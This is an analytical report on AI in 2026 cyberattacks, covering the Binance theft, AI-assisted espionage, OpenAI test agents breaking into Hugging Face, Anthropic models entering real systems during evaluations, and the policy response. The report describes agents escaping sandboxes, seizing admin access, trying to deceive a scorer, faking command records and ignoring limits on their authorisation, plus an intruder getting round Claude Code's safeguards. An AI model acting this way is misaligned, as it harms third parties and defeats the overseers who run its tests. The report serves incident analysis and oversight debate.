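Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He also told the Oxford Union, a debating society, that cryptocurrency firms suffer three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026).

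Segal saw little sign of this in the Binance attack. He told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI was the new element, and that the attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter and reused passwords. "None of it required a model," he said. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, wrote in the column *AI & Law* that nobody had confirmed whether the attackers used AI, but thought it likely because they had breached such a well-protected exchange.

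The public evidence favours Segal. North Korean hackers had robbed large exchanges before, so the difficulty of the target is weak evidence that they used AI. Zhao was talking about hacking in general, and it is more comfortable for an exchange to blame a powerful new technology than its own controls. However, the attackers destroyed many of their tools and traces as they went, so investigators could have missed signs that an AI model helped write the code or the recruiter's messages.

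Even the laundering, which looked automated, may have needed no AI. The tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was probably conventional automation under human supervision, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

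### Which levers were available, and what they achieved

A human attacker can be named, charged, sanctioned or cut off from money and services, and a government can put pressure on the state that protects them. The available responses differed between the two attacks, mainly because the spies wanted information and the thieves wanted money.

| Lever | Espionage campaign | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
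| Naming the attacker | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group about two months after noticing it | The FBI blamed North Korea within two days, and North Korea denied it |
| Closing accounts | Anthropic closed the accounts it found | Companies blocked some transfers, but several platforms said they could not |
| Tracing funds | Little use, since the group stole information | Investigators and companies froze, seized or returned over $2.9 billion |
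| Indictment | Anthropic's report names no individuals | No convictions, but prosecutors have gone to court for the coins |
| Sanctions | None reported | The US had announced some the day before, over another scheme |
| Diplomacy | None reported | None reported |

The FBI's accusation had a practical use, because the agency also published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to refuse money from them. But public accusations have a poor record of deterring North Korea. The FBI had already blamed the same group, which it calls TraderTraitor, for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. Suspected North Korean hacks have caused more than $13 billion in losses since 2021, according to figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis that Greig quotes. The average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021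 to $185 million in 2026.

Anthropic's attribution to China is harder for a government to act on. The company's report does not present the evidence, and its name for the group, GTG-1002, does not identify anyone a prosecutor could charge or a finance ministry could sanction.

Closing accounts was the most direct measure against the spies, but it worked only because they used a commercial model. If they had run a model on their own computers, no outside company could have read their requests or closed their accounts. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it took place on the company's own platform, where a team watches for abuse. The American government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

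Investigators had more to work with in the Binance theft because it involved money. The Secret Service said its staff began identifying and freezing stolen funds within minutes. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, can often block particular coins. Binance counted about $2.85 billion in frozen assets by 3 November. Almost three weeks later, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the total at just over $2.9 billion, or about 46 per cent of what the thieves took. The two figures may not cover exactly the same assets, but they suggest that most of the freezing happened in the first few days.

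Freezing money does not return it to its owner. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that the official total combines frozen, seized and returned coins, and that the Justice Department has not said how much Binance has got back. The $1.17 billion in coins that prosecutors asked a court for on 23 November were already restricted, so they do not add to the total. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that a judge will decide who has a rightful claim to them. Prosecutors also need the help of Circle, the private company that issues the stablecoin, which has agreed to create replacement coins if they win. Still, this kind of case has a large advantage over an indictment, because a court can decide who owns the coins without a hacker in custody.

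It is less clear that seizures hurt North Korea. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone will freeze it. If Barnhart is right, a later seizure costs the launderers more than the thieves. The seizure could still reduce North Korea's income from the next theft, because a launderer who expects to lose half the coins will not pay more than half their value.

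Sanctions had little visible effect. On 28 October, a day before the theft, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced sanctions against ten people and one entity for helping North Koreans take remote computing jobs at American companies. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that two were Russians accused of laundering about $3.5 million each. Their combined $7 million is about a thousandth of what was stolen from Binance the next day. Sanctions also help explain the thefts, because North Korea steals cryptocurrency partly to get foreign currency that sanctions deny it, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

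Diplomacy was even less useful. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, Washington could ask Russia to arrest criminals without accusing the Russian government of the crime. The same request makes little sense when the government itself is the suspect. China might be able to act against launderers on its territory if it chose to, but it has no similar reason to expose spies who work for it.

### What AI changes when people are in charge

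AI reduces the labour an attack needs. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Jiwon Lim's essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The intruder directed every stage personally, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to study hundreds of servers and refine the attack code. Claude Code refused at first, but forty minutes later the intruder had got round its safeguards and was using it in a live attack.

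That speed leaves defenders less time to react. Lee cites a case, disclosed by Google in September 2026, in which an intruder used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login details in under six hours. According to CSIS, attackers also start looking for vulnerable machines within minutes of a flaw being announced, often before security staff have finished reading the announcement. A defence that needs a person to approve each response is poorly suited to attacks this fast, even familiar ones.

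A smaller workforce also gives the police fewer people to catch. An accomplice may boast, quarrel over money or testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence, a deal the police cannot offer Claude. The Binance theft still needed people to recruit an engineer, interview him and launder the money, and any of them might one day expose the others. In the espionage campaign, Claude also kept detailed records, which let one operator take over from another and made each easier to replace.

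North Korea's remote workers have partly replaced accomplices with software. CSIS reports that they use AI to create false identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and work three or four jobs at once. A separate North Korean scheme used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months, according to the FBI. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* reports that investigators have since disrupted the scheme's infrastructure.

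Attackers who use a commercial model also leave a new kind of evidence with the company that runs it. Anthropic could see the operators' instructions, the false story they told Claude and the steps it took for them. Few human accomplices could give investigators such a complete record. Attackers can avoid this by running a model whose weights are free to download, but they then have to find and pay for the compute themselves.

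CSIS expects AI to make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators have often recognised hackers by how they write and program, and these habits disappear when a model produces the emails and code. The Binance case suggests that this matters less when the aim is money, because stolen coins leave a trail whoever wrote the code. Espionage leaves no such trail, so governments may find spies harder to identify.

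### Does AI only make old methods faster?

The CSIS essay from spring 2026 mainly argues that AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and easier without changing what they consist of. The security firm CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on known techniques. Deceptive emails are an old method, but Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written ones as on traditional ones.

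Lim argues that moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI because they can correct its mistakes and use the extra labour. Elite state hackers already have most of what AI offers, while beginners cannot tell when its code is wrong. The errors in the espionage campaign support this point, since an operator who could not recognise a false result would have wasted time on it. But the group behind the campaign was well resourced and had state support, so moderately skilled groups are not the only ones that benefit.

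The Binance theft fits the essay's main argument. Security experts had warned about fake job interviews for years, and the attackers needed patience more than new technology. Other thefts in 2026 look similar. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes North Korean-linked groups using AI for two techniques that predate it, impersonation and automated searches for weaknesses. Such thefts had brought in over $600 million by April.

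The argument is weaker where it treats speed and cost as minor changes, because attackers can reach many more victims when each attempt costs less, even if their method stays the same. The division of work between people and AI also changed quickly. People were still directing the operations in cases that Anthropic identified in June 2025, but they were mostly approving Claude's proposals in the espionage campaign it noticed that September.

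Lim's claim that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" became outdated the fastest. In the same essay, Lim reported that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious unknown flaws and could write working attack code 72.4 per cent of the time in testing. Lim was somewhat reassured that Anthropic had given the model only to selected companies. That restriction kept the model from most criminals but could not prevent accidents during a developer's own tests. A few months later, AI agents broke into real companies that no person had chosen as targets. Criminals may still prefer to keep people in charge, as they did in the Binance theft, but autonomous attacks were technically much easier than Lim suggested.

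The essay's practical advice holds up better. CSIS recommends fixing known flaws quickly, checking identities more strictly, giving each account only the access it needs and dividing networks so that one break-in does not expose everything. Such limits might have made it harder to get from one engineer's laptop to Binance's wallets, and they would slow an AI agent that had no human operator, so they are worth having whoever is behind an attack. CSIS also urges policymakers not to build policy around speculative worst cases, and says that for now the threat is not an autonomous agent attacking critical infrastructure. That advice made sense for setting priorities in the spring of 2026, but a government that followed it would have had no plan for the break-ins of that summer.

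## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until nine days after it began. Hugging Face responded as it would have to any criminal intrusion, then learned that the agents belonged to one of its customers. This is the best-documented attack so far in which no person chose the target.

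### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them. Its instructions allowed agents to retrieve the flag only by exploiting the specified flaw.

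The test's designers put the share of exercises with no solution at 30 to 40 per cent, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI let the three investigators, who came from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (an AI safety group), study the incident on its premises. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 198 exercises that no model had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

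The agents worked in sandboxes, environments with no direct connection to the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a shared internal library, which agents had been misusing since the spring. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the library asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and later that month some of them used a flaw in the library to reach the internet.

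On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and OpenAI discovered that agents had made themselves administrators. It rebuilt Artifactory without the old messages, closed the flaw and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

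OpenAI saved some research time by not stopping the test in June, but it exposed other companies to a much larger loss. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, which suggests that the decision came from poor information more than from a calculated risk.

### From a message board to a break-in

The agents had a new message board within about two days of the rebuild. On 8 July one agent, stuck on an impossible exercise, asked for help by writing its question into the name of a folder. Within a few hours, over 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July the board had roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. Agents gave each other assignments, shared code and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their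 messages cryptographically.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

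This search led them to Hugging Face. On 9 July an agent noticed that the platform hosted records of an AI model attempting a similar test. The next day another agent found 14 users' access credentials exposed in a public dataset. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose files, including credentials for internal systems. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access in several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

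OpenAI (2026) initially said that the models had wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful, so a defender could hardly have predicted their next move from their motive.

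At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Activity had therefore already fallen when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, just over two days after its files were first disclosed. It is unclear how much further the agents would have got if their coordinators had kept running.

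### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole operation to an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model the system ran on, but supposed that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model that had none. It reported the case to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking, but still did not name an operator.

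OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents were taking over part of the infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from a talk that OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

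A week after it ended the break-in, Hugging Face learned that no person had been directing the attack. OpenAI told the public the next day. The discovery came from comparing the two companies' records. The FBI's knowledge of criminal groups, which had helped it quickly name DarkSide after the Colonial attack, would have been little help here.

### What the responders could do

Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not stop the agents themselves. It closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also got the cloud company Modal to shut the agents out of a customer's sandbox that they had been using as a base. Some agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for the service to recover. Others went back to attacking Artifactory and regained administrator access there on 13 July.

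The company also had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model in-house kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

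The providers had reason to block such requests, because a filter that trusted anyone claiming to be a defender would also help attackers. The spies who used Claude in 2025 had made that claim. But AI companies also have a stronger incentive to refuse than to help, because they take the blame when their models help a criminal, while the victim suffers most of the harm when a model refuses to help investigate.

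Providers can reduce this problem by checking defenders' identities in advance. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of filter while studying the attack, and OpenAI lifted it for them. Such arrangements help most when made before an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises organisations to test their AI tools on real malicious material beforehand and to keep a model they can run themselves. That is easier for Hugging Face, which works with such models every day, than for a hospital or a town council.

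Only OpenAI, which controlled the machines, could switch the agents off. It stopped the active tests after the alarm of 19 July. Early on 20 July it disabled 311 storage areas that served the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked away their weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, it found and shut down one more version.

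An agent with no operator would have been far harder to stop. Responders would have had to find each company that supplied its compute and persuade it to act, and nobody would have held a central record of the agent's reasoning. Hugging Face would also have had nobody to ask for compensation. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for the release of the attack's details and $100 million worth of compute for cyber defence. California later sued OpenAI.

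But a known operator also controls the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more. The company released its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had decided which dates the outside investigators could examine, and it could remove confidential information from their report. Their agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting decisions.

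They also had only six days on site and around 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of the numbers and the order of events is fairly reliable, because they could match messages to the recorded actions that produced them. Their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is weaker, because they might have missed agents that hid successfully.

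### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had entered the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions and learned of them only because of its search. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

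In every case, Anthropic had asked the model to capture a flag and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, a testing firm, had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to the real internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
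|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
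| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica at first, and stopped when it concluded otherwise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment in the models. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed what it told them, and that this was perhaps reasonable. In September it changed its assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing the task recklessly.

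Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. The internal model had stopped on its own in the original run but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

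Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures may not apply to real networks, because the newer models caused harm only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, the reruns show that the false instruction explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's revised account also deserves some weight because it is less flattering to the company than its first account. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

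Some incidents did not involve a false instruction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

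### Who chose Hugging Face?

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill with exercises that had fixed targets. Instead of doing the exercises, the agents set out to deceive the scorer, and they chose to look for clues at Hugging Face. Their instructions did not cover this, as at least one of them recognised: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Because the agents chose the aim of the break-in, they were its principal actors, even though they were pursuing a good score on a test that people had given them.

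One objection is that OpenAI's choices led to the agents' choices, because it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and then gave it impossible exercises. This matters more for deciding who is responsible than for deciding who set the aim. A firm that pays its staff only for sales deserves much of the blame if one of them bribes a customer, but the employee still decided whom to bribe.

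The agents' behaviour also varied in ways that a simple malfunction would not explain. One declined to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked whether it might email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack joined it. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify carrying on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

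Anthropic's warning against taking a model's stated reasons at face value also applies to these quotations. The conclusion about who chose the target depends less on the quotations, because the logs show agents finding the credentials, sharing them and assigning the work.

The incidents at Anthropic are less clear. Its models had instructions to break into something and no limits on where to look. Opus 4.7 had a valid instruction but attacked the wrong company, which had the same name as the intended target. Mythos 5 had no information about the security firm until the firm's scanner installed the model's package. Neither a person nor the model chose that victim, but the model chose a method that could hit anybody.

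### Was this an ordinary security failure?

Many security specialists think the agents' choices matter less than the conditions that let them out. They can point to familiar mistakes throughout the technical evidence. OpenAI gave many of its test environments the same Artifactory password, and its staff let the test run after the alert in June. Hugging Face's servers processed datasets in a way that allowed a malicious one to run code. McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, said the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's case.

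SANS Internet Storm Center also considered the techniques ordinary and only the autonomy new. It added that a company might advertise its product by announcing how dangerous it is, and recommended scepticism until someone independent confirmed the story. METR and Redwood Research have since investigated and confirmed much of the agents' behaviour, but they did not check OpenAI's own report.

The developers' findings partly support the specialists. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it repeated the exercises with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the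 internet.

However, stronger containment would not have removed the agents' tendency to probe systems outside their task. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that such attempts had become more common as training went on, because they sometimes earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a good score, which made similar conduct more likely later. Mythos 5 did not need to break through any containment, and it carried on despite considerable evidence that the systems outside were real.

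The agents also adapted to repairs. OpenAI closed their route through Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July they had found another. OpenAI fixed the flaw and restarted the system, as teams tend to do when they treat such an incident as a fault. A team that expects an opponent will instead keep the system off until it understands what the opponent was trying to do. The specialists' description is incomplete on this point, although most of the precautions they recommend are right.

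The agents were unusual opponents because they showed no interest in money beyond what a task required and put their effort into fooling the automated scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small tests. A threat to switch the agents off would probably not have deterred them. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own exercise or end their run, because the results could help the others, and many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Cutting off the agents' access was more effective. After Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials, an agent tried one, found that it no longer worked and posted on the message board that this route was closed.

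## The political response to the AI break-ins of 2026

The American government issued binding security rules within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. By early December, more than four months later, Congress had passed no law in response, and the White House had mainly obtained voluntary promises from AI companies. Many people had asked for more, including employees and heads of those companies, forty attorneys general and the Australian prime minister. But they wanted to restrain an American company with paying customers, and no existing law clearly applied to what its agents had done.

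### Promises, requests and binding orders

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Forced Anthropic to withdraw two models | Binding, until the models returned on 1 July |
| 28 July | Over 1,100 AI company employees | Asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development | None |
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to keep evidence and stop the tests | A demand, with legal action possible |
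| 24 September | 25 other attorneys general | Asked Congress to regulate AI developers | None |
| 29 September | White House and AI companies | Signed the Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 30 September | California | Subpoenaed OpenAI | Binding |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | Binding if a court agrees |
| November | Presidents Trump and Xi | Discussed "joint guardrails" | None |
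| 3 December | White House | Announced deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress | Put forward three main proposals | Binding if passed |

Only the June order and the California subpoena bound a company as soon as officials issued them, and the June order came before the break-ins.

The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signatories asked the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted governments to be able to slow this work down, but did not ask anyone to stop it.

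State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, enforce consumer protection law. In early August, Iowa's Brenna Bird led 15 of them in telling OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also wanted OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Park (2026), in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*, notes that all 15 were Republicans and that their demand arrived on the day the Republican White House was seeking voluntary cooperation. In September, 25 attorneys general whose offices had not signed the August letter, including California's Rob Bonta, asked Congress for mandatory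 oversight of safety testing and for government investigators with direct access to company records.

The White House continued to rely on cooperation with AI companies. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", which is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors, who may therefore start work before they have standards to check against. A company that misses either deadline would break its promise without breaking any law.

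Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three congressional proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the model behind most of the attack was still in testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, addresses the problem more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

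The Australian and British governments also raised concerns, but their statements did not bind any company to do anything. In late September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website holding non-sensitive health statistics. *As rogue AI agents target governments* (Siew, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to an agency's general inbox. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was too slow, and promised "legal consequences". In October, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents.

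In September, Washington announced a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The channel may matter more in an emergency, because a Chinese ministry that found American agents in its network would want to know within hours whether the American government had sent them.

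### Why a domestic company is harder to restrain

A government order to stop a risky kind of test would hurt the developer first, which helps explain the slow federal response. The developer's next product would be delayed, some customers would go to rivals, and investors would want an explanation. The developer can make this case to officials in person, and those officials rely on it for the facts on which they would base the order.

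If the government restricted a model, the users who already relied on it would lose too, including some who use it to defend against attacks. Before the June order, Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model to companies that maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. Anthropic then extended access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026). Withdrawing such a model protects the public from it but leaves more flaws for others to exploit, a trade-off that doesn't arise when the police arrest a gang.

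The US government also buys AI, and its interest in restricting the technology is mixed. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to assure it that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

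The people who would gain from restraint are much harder to organise. Most will never know that it kept an agent out of their computers. A company that suffers a break-in may have business reasons to keep quiet. Hugging Face, whose customers include OpenAI, decided not to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), believes there are "structural reasons" for that decision. His group sued OpenAI instead.

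If this argument is right, the toughest demands should come from people who have little to lose by making them. That fits a small nonprofit, the attorney general of Iowa and the prime minister of a country that did not build the model. It does not fit California, which is home to many of the leading AI companies and benefits from their success, yet took the strongest legal action of any government after July. This may be because a state attorney general can build a reputation on such a case without being responsible for the Pentagon's suppliers or for competition with China. The argument therefore explains the federal government's caution better than it explains the behaviour of American officials in general.

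### Why company heads asked for limits

Surprisingly, several heads of AI companies asked for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

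A chief executive can sincerely support a law that would make every developer delay, yet decline to delay before the law passes. Suppose a delay costs a developer $1 billion if it waits alone and loses customers to its rivals, but $300 million if they all wait. The developer values the lower risk of a disaster at $100 million if it waits alone, since a rival might still cause one, and at $500 million if everyone waits. Waiting alone leaves it $900 million worse off, while a law that binds all developers leaves it $200 million better off.

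David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Leading companies can pay for audits and endure long waits more easily than new competitors can, so strict rules may protect their position. The 25 attorneys general who wrote to Congress evidently took this risk seriously, because they asked for safeguards against regulation that weakens competition.

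The best evidence for Sacks's view is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

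Amodei's November plan is harder to explain as capture, because a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no law required this and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The wider benefit may be tiny. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is roughly what one would expect when only one company slows down.

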